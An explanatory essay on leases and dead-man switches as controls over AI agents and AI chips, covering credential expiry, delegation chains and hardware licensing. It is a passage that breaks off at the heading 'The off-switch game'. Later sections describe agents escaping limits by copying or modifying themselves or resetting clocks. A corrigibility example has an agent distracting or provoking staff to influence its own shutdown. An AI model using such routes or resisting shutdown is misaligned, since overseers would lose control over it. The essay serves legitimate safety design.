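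| A reply to a fresh random number, signed with a secret key | Something with access to the key is answering now, so it isn't a recording |
| An engineer's answer to a question about the last hour's work | Someone has probably looked at the work |

Even the last of these is weaker than it looks, because the engineer could give the question to another AI. The signed reply proves little if the agent can access the key, so the key should be kept on a separate device that the agent cannot use.

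A person can't answer questions every ten seconds, so the human and automatic checks have to run at different speeds. The monitor could send a signed summary every ten seconds, and the agent would stop soon after the summaries stopped. An engineer could answer a question once an hour. If the engineer missed one, the agent would lose access to the live service but could keep testing fixes. The milder fallback makes sense because an engineer will miss far more checks than a machine will, usually for ordinary reasons.

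### When silence enables a launch

A dead-man switch doesn't have to turn anything off. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later described how it was meant to work in that situation.

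The leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions and check whether its links to the military command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country transmitting launch orders to the nuclear missiles.

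Perimeter's mechanism is much like a dead-man's handle, in that the loss of a signal from the people in charge triggers a response without their order. But in Perimeter, that loss gave the officers in the bunker a new power. A false trip could have helped start a nuclear war, rather than just delaying passengers as it would on a train. That is a good reason to require evidence of explosions as well as the loss of signal, and to leave the final step to people.

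Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning on radar could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved real. Without it, he might have felt that he had to launch at once. Yarynich may be right, but this benefit came from discouraging leaders from deciding hastily. A dead-man switch is restrictive only if it triggers a restrictive action, and Perimeter still failed toward more capability once the signal stopped.

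A company could easily give the overnight agent a switch like Perimeter by accident, so that the agent gains power when a signal stops. For example, the agent might need approval from the engineer on call before deploying a risky fix, but the company, worried about outages, might count a request as approved if nobody answers within 15 minutes. If the engineer falls asleep, the agent can then deploy any change 15 minutes after requesting it. If unanswered requests wait until morning instead, some urgent fixes will be late, and the company may need to pay a second engineer to stay awake.

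## Leases: authority that ends unless it is renewed

The overnight agent's access to the live service lapses at midnight unless the engineer on call confirms it. This is a lease, which grants authority for a fixed term and ends unless someone renews it. A lease resembles a slow dead-man switch, since both depend on something arriving in time. But the switch's heartbeat arrives every few seconds and shows little more than that the sender is still working. A lease can run for months, and each renewal is a chance to ask whether the holder should still have the authority.

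### Ten seconds on a file server

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for keeping copies of shared files up to date. Workstations on a network keep local copies of files because fetching them from the central server every time is slow. A copy goes stale when somebody changes the original. So the server sends each copy with a lease, which gives the workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". For the next ten seconds, say, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server won't change the file without that workstation's approval. After that, the workstation has to check again. If the workstation has crashed when somebody wants to change the file, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

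With a short term, a crashed machine holds everyone else up only briefly. With a long one, the server handles fewer renewals. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers the read that prompted it and about Rt more. Renewal traffic is therefore about 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if the workstation checked every time. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864, which gives these figures if messages take no time to travel:

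| Term | Renewal traffic | Longest wait for a crashed machine |
|---|---|---|
| None (check every time) | 100% | none |
| 1 second | 54% | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 60 seconds |

Extending the lease term to a few seconds achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in server load. With a ten-second term, the server's total load was within 5% of what it would have been if leases never expired. These measurements came from one machine recompiling one program, so other systems may need a different term, but load is likely to level off in a similar way wherever the holder uses its authority often. Renewing an AI agent's lease may take microseconds if software checks a list, or ten minutes if an engineer has to read a log.

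Leases also need accurate clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow will keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. One whose clock runs fast will stop using its lease early and request it again, which only adds extra messages. Gray and Cheriton could treat bad clocks as rare accidents, but an agent that administers its own machine could set the clock back. The service the agent is trying to use should therefore keep the time.

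### Leases against revocation

Instead of letting authority run out, revocation ends it early by an explicit message or act. Gray and Cheriton compared leases with the Andrew file system, whose workstations could keep using their copies of files until the server notified them of a change. If the notice didn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation might go on using old data. To limit the damage, workstations also checked in every ten minutes, which in effect put a ten-minute lease behind the revocation message. With leases alone, Gray and Cheriton wrote, failures "result only in reduced performance", as long as the clocks work.

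Suppose a thief copies the overnight agent's key to the live service. If the key is on a lease of length L and the theft is equally likely at any moment in the term, the thief can use the key for L/2 on average and L at most, even if nobody notices the theft. Revocation can be much faster, but it requires somebody to notice the theft and the revocation message to arrive. Say the company usually revokes a stolen key within 10 minutes, but 5% of revocations fail. If revocation fails, the key works until the company's annual password change, which is half a year away on average.

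| Arrangement | Average exposure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation only | 0.95 × 10 minutes + 0.05 × 182.5 days ≈ 9 days | 1 year |
| 24-hour lease only | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Both | 0.95 × 10 minutes + 0.05 × 12 hours ≈ 46 minutes | 24 hours |

The nine-day average combines ten-minute incidents with a few that last for months. The lease hardly changes the ten-minute ones but cuts the long ones to a day.

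A clever thief would do better than these averages. Striking just after a renewal gives the thief nearly the full 24 hours. A thief who can block the revocation message raises its failure rate from 5% to 100%, which increases the average exposure to half a year under revocation alone but leaves it at 12 hours with the lease.

### Web certificates

The web has used both methods since the 1990s. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Anyone who steals the matching secret key can impersonate the bank to people whose traffic they can intercept. The authority can revoke the certificate, and a browser can check whether it has been revoked. But the authority's server may be down, or a hotel's wifi may block the check until the guest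 logs in. If browsers blocked the connection whenever the check failed, they would often block it for no good reason, so they have mostly let it proceed.

In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The thief has to intercept the victim's traffic to use the stolen key, and can block the check while doing so. Chrome stopped making the check by default that year and now relies on a selective list of revocations that Google sends out in advance. Firefox more recently started downloading a compressed list that is far more complete. These lists work better than a last-moment check because the thief would have to block the download before the attack.

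Expiry needs no message at all. The certificate contains its own end date, and the browser compares that with the clock. If the date has passed, the browser stops and shows a full-page warning. (Users can click past it on many sites, though not on those whose owners have ruled that out.)

Because revocation worked so badly, the industry shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates. The limit was five years in 2012 and 398 days by late 2020. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted Apple's proposal to cut the limit in steps to 47 days, with no votes against.

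| Start date | Longest lifetime | Average exposure after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Expiry also stops legitimate operators who forget to renew. A very expensive false trip of this kind began on 6 December 2018, when a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile phone networks. O2's network in Britain, which carried about 32 million users including customers of other brands, lost its data service until the next morning. SoftBank's customers in Japan lost service for more than four hours.

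A lapse at the credit agency Equifax had the opposite effect. An Equifax device decrypted traffic on part of the company's network and inspected it for signs of attack. The device's certificate had expired many months before hackers broke in during 2017, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. The hackers spent about two and a half months taking data on some 147 million people. Staff noticed suspicious traffic almost as soon as they installed a new certificate. Expiry takes authority away from whatever holds the certificate, which at Equifax was the monitor. If the monitor that watches the overnight agent works on a lease, the agent's access should end whenever the monitor's does.

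### When renewal becomes automatic

A company with 1,000 certificates has to make about 900 renewals a year if certificates can last 398 days, and about 7,800 if they can last only 47. Hardly anyone would do that many by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, has issued 90-day certificates since 2015, partly to push website owners to automate renewal. The site's software requests a certificate, receives a random token from the authority, and publishes it at an agreed place on the site, where the authority checks for it. The software usually starts renewing about a month before the old certificate expires, which gives staff weeks to fix a failed renewal.

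Automatic renewal prevents most outages like Ericsson's, but it can turn a lease into a standing grant, because the authority continues without anyone deciding that it should. Gray and Cheriton noticed that if a workstation extended its leases before they expired, to avoid waiting, it would keep renewing them while idle, even on files nobody was using. A forgotten agent could renew its own keys in the same way for years.

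Website certificates partly avoid this because the holder could fail the renewal test (what the holder must show to get an extension). For example, someone who has sold a web address can no longer publish the token there. The 2025 rules also cut how long an authority may rely on an old proof of control, from 398 days to 10 days by 2029, so nearly every renewal will need a new proof.

But the token doesn't show whether a thief has the secret key. Common renewal software makes a new key each time, so a stolen key becomes useless when the old certificate expires. If the operator has set the software to keep the same key, each renewal also extends the thief's access.

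The effect of a weak test is easy to calculate. Suppose each test catches dangerous authority with probability c, independently of the tests before it. The authority then gets through an average of (1 − c)/c renewals that it should have failed, so the average exposure is

L/2 + L(1 − c)/c = L(1/c − 1/2).

For a 24-hour lease, the results are:

| Chance that a test catches the problem | Average exposure |
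|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours |
| 50% | 36 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 days |
| 0% | no limit |

The true figures are probably worse, because a test that misses a problem one day is likely to miss it the next day for the same reason.

The formula also gives a reason not to shorten a lease too far when people do the renewing. Suppose the company halves the term to 12 hours, and the engineer, who now has twice as many renewals to do, becomes half as likely to catch a problem. If c falls from 50% to 25%, average exposure rises from 36 hours to 42. (Approval prompts in coding agents put the same strain on people's attention.)

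For the overnight agent, a useful renewal test might require the monitor's complete log of the previous term, a passing score on a few tasks with known answers, and the name of an employee who still wants the agent to have this access. The name matters because people change jobs, and a lease should be hard to renew once the agent's sponsor has left. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, suggests that security teams keep a table of the jobs they give to AI agents, recording for each job how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable for it and when the grant expires.

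A permission can also depend on a fact staying the same. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's guidance for its models, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. If a fraudster swaps the account number, the agent asks before sending any money, whereas a monthly renewal of its permission might come weeks after the swap.

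### The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, applied something very like a lease to AI agents. An assistant and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. The scope must also include a shutdown timer, and when the time is up, the assistant must stop work and wait for the user to agree to a new scope. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a standard form, with fields for the permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London, and it proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings.

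The maximum cost works as a lease that runs out with use, which is valuable because a time limit restricts an agent less as the agent gets faster. An agent that works ten times as quickly can do ten times as much good or harm in 24 hours, but it still can't book more than $4,000 of travel. The company could similarly let the overnight agent make 50 changes to the live service before needing renewal.

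A timer that expires halfway through a job can leave a database half-moved. Under the 2025 text, the assistant was supposed to plan for an abrupt stop before doing anything irreversible, for example by saving a backup, doing a dry run or writing down how to reverse each step. These precautions make a short lease much less disruptive.

The timer is weak because it is an instruction to the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document. The standard form would let OpenAI's platform enforce the limits, so that, like a good dead-man switch, they would work without the agent's cooperation.

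OpenAI published a substantial revision of its Model Spec in October 2026. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the revision added a principle that models must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, pause or shut them down. The principle has Root status, so no developer or user can override it, and it also covers human control of future models. The revision lowered the section on limiting side effects from Root to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post on the thezvi blog, regretted this change, but noted that Anthropic's Opus model described it as making no practical difference. He also noted a new rule against getting round restrictions by delegating the work.

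The comparison in 日本時事新聞 does not list the shutdown timer among the changes. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI kept the timer, because the comparison covers only changes since the previous version, from August 2026. The new principle would not replace the timer, because a model that accepts every order to stop still needs someone to give the order.

OpenAI's newer products will make timers harder to use. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) described dots, always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities across a user's apps. People want such an agent so that they can stop thinking about the work. With a timer, they would have to think about it again at regular intervals, and they would be tempted to automate the renewals.

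### Authority passed down a chain

An agent that starts sub-agents has to give them some of its authority, and careless delegation can let that authority outlast the agent's lease. If the overnight agent's access ends at 6 a.m. but it can give a sub-agent access until noon, the real limit is noon.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each agent in a chain must receive less authority than the one above it. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of all unexpired permissions along the chain. A delegated permission therefore cannot outlast its parent.

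Suppose the overnight agent starts a testing agent at 1 a.m. At 2 a.m. the testing agent starts a third agent to read logs, and tries to give it more authority than the testing agent itself has.

| Agent | Permissions in its own grant | Stated expiry | What it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight agent | Code, test server, live service | 6 a.m. | All three until 6 a.m. |
| Testing agent | Code, test server | 3 a.m. | Both until 3 a.m. |
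| Log reader | Test server, payroll database | 5 a.m. | The test server until 3 a.m. |

The log reader can't open the payroll database because neither agent above it has that permission. Its access to the test server ends at the earliest of the three expiry times. If the company withdraws the overnight agent's access at 2:30, the other two agents lose theirs too, provided the test server checks the whole chain at every request. A server that checked only the log reader's own grant would let it in until 5 a.m.

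Credentials can be built to enforce part of this. Tallam traces the idea to macaroons, a kind of credential that Google researchers and colleagues described in 2014. The service issues a credential with a signature that only it could have made. To add a condition, such as "only until 3 a.m.", the holder feeds the old signature and the condition into a one-way function, which produces a new signature. The holder passes on the conditions and the new signature, but not the old one. The recipient can add further conditions in the same way, but can't remove any, because that would require reversing the function to recover the old signature.

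In tests of the part of Tallam's system that makes these decisions, delegated authority narrowed correctly in every trial. Each decision took less than ten microseconds, so speed is not a reason to skip the check. The tests did not include live agents attacking the system, and Tallam argues for the system's guarantees but does not formally prove them.

Under this rule, when the overnight agent's lease runs out, every job beneath it stops, including any that were going well. The easiest fix is to give that agent a very long lease, but this weakens the limit for the whole chain. It would be better for the agent to renew often, with a real test each time, and for the jobs below it to save their progress.

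### Agents that copy or change themselves

A timer inside an agent's software is a poor lease if the agent can copy itself, since the copy may start with a fresh timer or none. An expiry date in the agent's credentials still works if the agent copies itself, because the service that checks them will refuse every copy after that date.

The time limit does not restrict the number of copies. If the overnight agent doubles its numbers every ten minutes, there are 64 copies after an hour, and together they have done 10.5 hours of work. The company has had ten times the exposure it expected, even though the time limit held. Copying also multiplies budgets. If each of the 64 copies inherits permission to make 50 changes, together they can make 3,200. The service should keep a single count for the whole family, so that all the copies share one budget.

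If an agent modifies itself, the company may never have given permission to the version that now holds the lease. In its 2025 text, OpenAI treated both self-modification and starting sub-agents as high-risk activities and prohibited them unless the assistant's instructions explicitly authorised them. The company granting the lease could also tie it to a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's model, code and settings. Any change would alter the fingerprint and end the lease until someone had tested the new version. Something outside the agent has to take the fingerprint, or a modified agent could report the old one. Even then, an agent that keeps notes from one night to the next may behave quite differently in June from how it did in January, with the same model and code.

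Expiring credentials also can't stop a copy of the model that doesn't need them. If someone steals the model and runs it on their own computers, it may never contact the company's servers. It will still need chips, and some researchers have proposed putting those on a lease too.

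## Chips that need a licence to keep running

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating AI through compute, the processing power it runs on. Large training runs need data centres that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. Compute also comes in units that regulators can count, unlike algorithms. These reasons are strongest for training, which takes thousands of chips working together. A thief may need only one server to run a stolen model, and a regulator is unlikely to find it.

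Suppose a government wants to turn off a warehouse of smuggled AI chips. It could send a stop signal, but the owner could block it by unplugging the network cable or building a metal room around the machines. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring licence is "the only reliable way" to build a remote off switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. An owner who blocks outside signals also blocks the licence renewal, so the chips stop running when the licence expires.

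The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed licences of this kind in January 2024. As Knight (2024) reported in Wired, a government or an international regulator would issue the licences and renew them periodically, and could cut off a developer by refusing to renew.

### A licence that arrives by firmware update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version, called offline licensing. A chipmaker could add it to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls it. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run for. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The chip then works like this:

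1. When it starts up, or uses up its current licence, it looks in its memory for a new one.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is sensible (not a negative number, for instance) and that the signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, it reports that it has none and does no computing.
4. If one passes, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
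5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. Any unused cycles are lost when the chip is switched off.

The design depends on several security features in the chip.

| Feature | What an owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Load altered firmware that has no licence check |
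| Rollback protection | Reinstall genuine firmware from before the check existed |
| Memory that the owner can't rewrite | Use one licence again and again |
| A fixed identity for each chip | Use one licence on thousands of chips |
| Signed reports on firmware and licence use | Hoard licences for use after a refusal |
| More than one usage meter | Interfere with the only meter |

The first four matter most, though a chip without suitable memory could request a new licence every time it starts. Petrie infers from public documentation that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has the essential features. The amount of free protected memory limits how short a licence can be, but it isn't clear how much the H100 has. Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life can take a new licence only every 18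 days on average, so the weekly licence in the example would be too short.

Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limit that Nvidia put into some graphics cards in 2021, because licensing doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. But within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a genuine driver that removed the limit from one model of card. Chip firmware is vulnerable to the same mistake, because a flawed but genuine release will keep working on any chip whose owner never installs the fix.

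### Thousands of switches in one chip

If a single firmware check enforces the licence, an attacker with physical access to the chip has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip, with each block acting as a separate dead-man switch.

When the chip powers up, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a single-use random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants permission. If they approve, they sign the number and return it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation the block lets through uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops letting operations through.

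Each block controls a small but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right according to their address. If enough blocks stop, data goes to the wrong place and the chip's results are useless. An attacker would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuitry next to them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker has to succeed only once.

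Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Old licences are no use to an attacker, because the chance that a new random number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁵.

Having thousands of blocks helps only if they fail independently. If an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating any one block and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating half of 10,000 blocks is practically zero. But if all the blocks share a design flaw, an attacker who finds it could defeat them all. Petrie suggests mixing several designs in each chip, including some with different cryptography and some that use no cryptography and rely on a long list of secret bits shared with the authority.

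### A chip that disables itself

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would instead place a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, and seal both inside a protective enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors the data and instructions that go in and out, so it can apply more specific rules. For example, it could require a licence only for very large training runs. It could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months or so, so that the rules themselves must be renewed regularly.

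An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, "without rendering the computing device permanently inoperable". One option it suggested was a self-destruct mechanism held back by electric power, so that cutting the power sets it off.

False trips would then be permanent, because a new licence can't restore a chip that destroyed itself when a battery went flat. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself this way each year, an owner with 10,000 chips at $40,000 each would lose $400,000 a year, which is bearable on hardware worth $400 million. But a power cut that outlasted the batteries could destroy every chip in the data centre.

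In the milder 2025 version, tampering makes the chip wipe its secret keys, so it can no longer prove anything about itself, and permanent destruction is optional. Petrie and colleagues also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. When a licence runs out, the chip could drop to a fallback mode that still lets it work in small clusters or run models the authorities have already approved. They compare this fallback to a bill of rights for chip owners. However, nobody could reliably make owners update it, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip.

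### Counting operations or counting days

A licence can limit how long a chip runs or how much work it does. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy at 40% of that rate. It wants to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act starts to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Together, the chips do

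10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The regulator could license each chip for 30 days, or for 10²¹ operations, which is one chip's share of the run.

| How hard the chips work | Work done under the 30-day licence | Time until the operations licence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of peak, as planned | 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations | 29 days |
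| 60%, after engineers improve the software | 1.56 × 10²⁵ operations | 19 days |
| 4%, on light duties | 0.10 × 10²⁵ operations | 289 days |

The operations licence stops a more efficient company from training a bigger model than planned, but a company that uses its chips lightly could keep running them for more than nine months after the regulator had decided to stop everyone. A sensible licence would limit both operations and time, and expire when either limit was reached.

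But a chip in a sealed room has no trustworthy outside clock. Measuring the licence in clock cycles, as Petrie does, is a reasonable compromise. Every AI chip can count them, and an owner who slows the chip down to make a licence last longer also slows the work. The example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles would cover a little under a quarter of this company's run, so the regulator would have to renew it four times for the run to finish, and could refuse each time.

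None of these meters measures what the chips are computing. If the company bought another 10,000 chips with the same allowance, it could train a model with twice as many operations. A guarantee processor could add up the operations that went into each model, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train several smaller networks separately and combine them into a larger system. They expect this to hurt performance, and suggest accounting for it when setting the limits.

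### Who holds the signing keys

A government that licensed every AI chip could shut down a company, or much of another country's economy, by not renewing licences. This is the most serious objection to chip licences, and better engineering won't remove it, because the design is meant to give the licensor the power to refuse. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several states to approve its rules, and say licences could also need several signatures.

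Petrie would not let chipmakers decide whether to grant a licence, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing their own customers. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved.

The number of signatures required should balance the risk of wrongful refusals against the risk of stolen keys. Suppose five governments each hold a key. Over a year, each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign and a separate 5% chance of having its key stolen.

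| Signatures needed | Chance that refusals block licences | Chance that thieves can forge them |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | under 0.0001% | 23% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 23% | under 0.0001% |

Requiring all five governments to approve a licence protects best against theft, but it also gives each of them a veto over everyone's chips. Requiring only three is a weaker compromise than it seems, because governments don't act independently. Three allies might easily refuse together, perhaps during a trade dispute with the country that owns the chips.

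Stolen signing keys would be especially hard to deal with in the embedded design, because the public key is part of the chip's wiring and nobody can replace it after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage. If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would use up their allowances and never run again. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though this also gives thieves more places to steal the keys from.

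### Chips that are hard to reach

Owners of air-gapped data centres (those with no connection to outside networks) could still use licensed chips. With the firmware design, they could email the regulator a list of chip identities and carry the licences in on a storage device. With the embedded design, they would also have to take the chips' random numbers out of the site. These total only about 10 kilobytes, but a security officer may object to any regular output from a secret site because somebody could hide stolen information in it.

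Power cuts are a bigger problem. In the embedded design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so every chip in the building would need a new licence before anyone could restart the work. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. This would help if only the network failed, but not if the chips also lost power.

Chips already sold are even harder to bring under a licence. New firmware can reach them only if their owners install it. Petrie's 2024 design relies on a legal requirement to install the update where possible, and otherwise makes the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. The warranty condition wouldn't influence smugglers, who have no warranty. The embedded blocks can't be added to existing chips. However, the problem should shrink with time. If the world's stock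 of AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up at most an eighth of it after three years.

Owners may also tamper with the chips. The broad classes of weakness are design errors, faults that an attacker induces from outside, physical changes to the circuits, sabotage at the factory and broken cryptography. Petrie's main test for the embedded design is whether it could stop a secret group with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that openly holds the chips is a more ambitious goal.

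Ansari argues that regulators should settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as international nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can open. This is sensible for data centres that inspectors can visit. But nobody will check for tampering in a smuggler's warehouse, where only a chip that stops working by itself would make a difference.

### The bill that tracks chips

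No AI chip on sale is known to stop working without a regulator's licence. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. Ansari also cited an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about four years after that.

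Nvidia has publicly rejected the idea under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the main American bill on chip security, quotes the slogan and says the group does not want these things either. The bill would make companies verify where advanced chips are after export, to catch smuggling to China. According to the advocacy group, the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

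One way to comply is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The supporters say the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. They argue that such software couldn't disable anything, because the chip would keep working even if someone moved it to another country. Air-gapped sites could use audits or certificates from an American company instead.

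The supporters are right about the location check itself. But the bill has gone through several versions, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the bill would also have had officials assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch. This would have required only a study, but a chipmaker could understandably worry that a requirement to add such mechanisms might follow.

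Industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, described the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

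The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it hadn't by 4 December.

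Nvidia has already moved in the same direction. On 30 November, it said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The company said this would help with "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It had given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

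Location checks have a permissive default. If a smuggler removes the software, the server gets no reply and the chip keeps training models. Somebody then has to notice the missing replies, rule out a network fault and take action against a buyer who may be a shell company. Reporting may work well with the customers least likely to smuggle, such as a legitimate cloud company that has good reason to keep replying because it wants to buy more chips.

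The bill's progress shows that politicians of both parties will support tracking chips. It is much weaker evidence that they would support a power to switch chips off, and the clause on kill switches suggests that the sponsors expected such a power to lose them votes. Tracking could still make licensing easier later, since both need a chip that can reliably prove its identity. Petrie and colleagues sketch such a path, in which governments first use the hardware to check compliance with export rules and may later use it to enforce limits on training. But the bill itself would leave smuggled chips running, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

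## Shutdown incentives: what the AI system has reason to do when permission runs out

A smuggler has an obvious reason to defeat a chip licence. The AI system running on the chip may have one too, because most tasks go better if the system doing them isn't switched off partway through. Suppose the overnight agent's goal is to fix as many bugs as it can. It will fix 50 if it works until morning and 20 if someone stops it at midnight, so staying on serves its goal even if it doesn't fear death.

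### A reward for stopping

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks how to build an agent without this incentive. It calls an agent corrigible if the agent cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. Such an agent wouldn't manipulate or deceive them, it would repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and any agents it created would be corrigible too. A corrigible overnight agent would tell the engineer that its monitor had crashed.

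The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right size of reward is hard to set. Suppose a full night's work is worth 50 points to the agent, shutting down on request is worth c points, and there is a 30% chance that the staff will press the button. The agent could give up 2 points' worth of work to distract the staff, which would cut that chance to 10%, or to provoke them, which would raise it to 50%.

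| What the agent does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Leaves the staff alone | 0.7 × 50 + 0.3c = 35 + 0.3c |
| Distracts them | 0.9 × 48 + 0.1c = 43.2 + 0.1c |
| Provokes them | 0.5 × 48 + 0.5c = 24 + 0.5c |

If c is below 41, the agent does best by distracting the people who can switch it off. If c is above 55, it does best by provoking them, and it might do real damage to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. The safe range for c also narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If it lost nothing, only c = 50 would work, and that figure would change whenever a new bug report made the night's work more valuable.

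They also doubt that penalties for manipulation would help. An agent that has a reason to mislead people also has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the general argument proves less than many people assume. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, being asked to stop changes what it has most reason to do. For example, Thorstad's dog wants to eat something it has just picked up, but drops it when told to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that knowing what most possible goals would favour doesn't tell us much about what a particular agent will do. These are fair points, but the company would still have to know which goals its own agent has, and nobody can yet check that reliably.

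### The off-switch game

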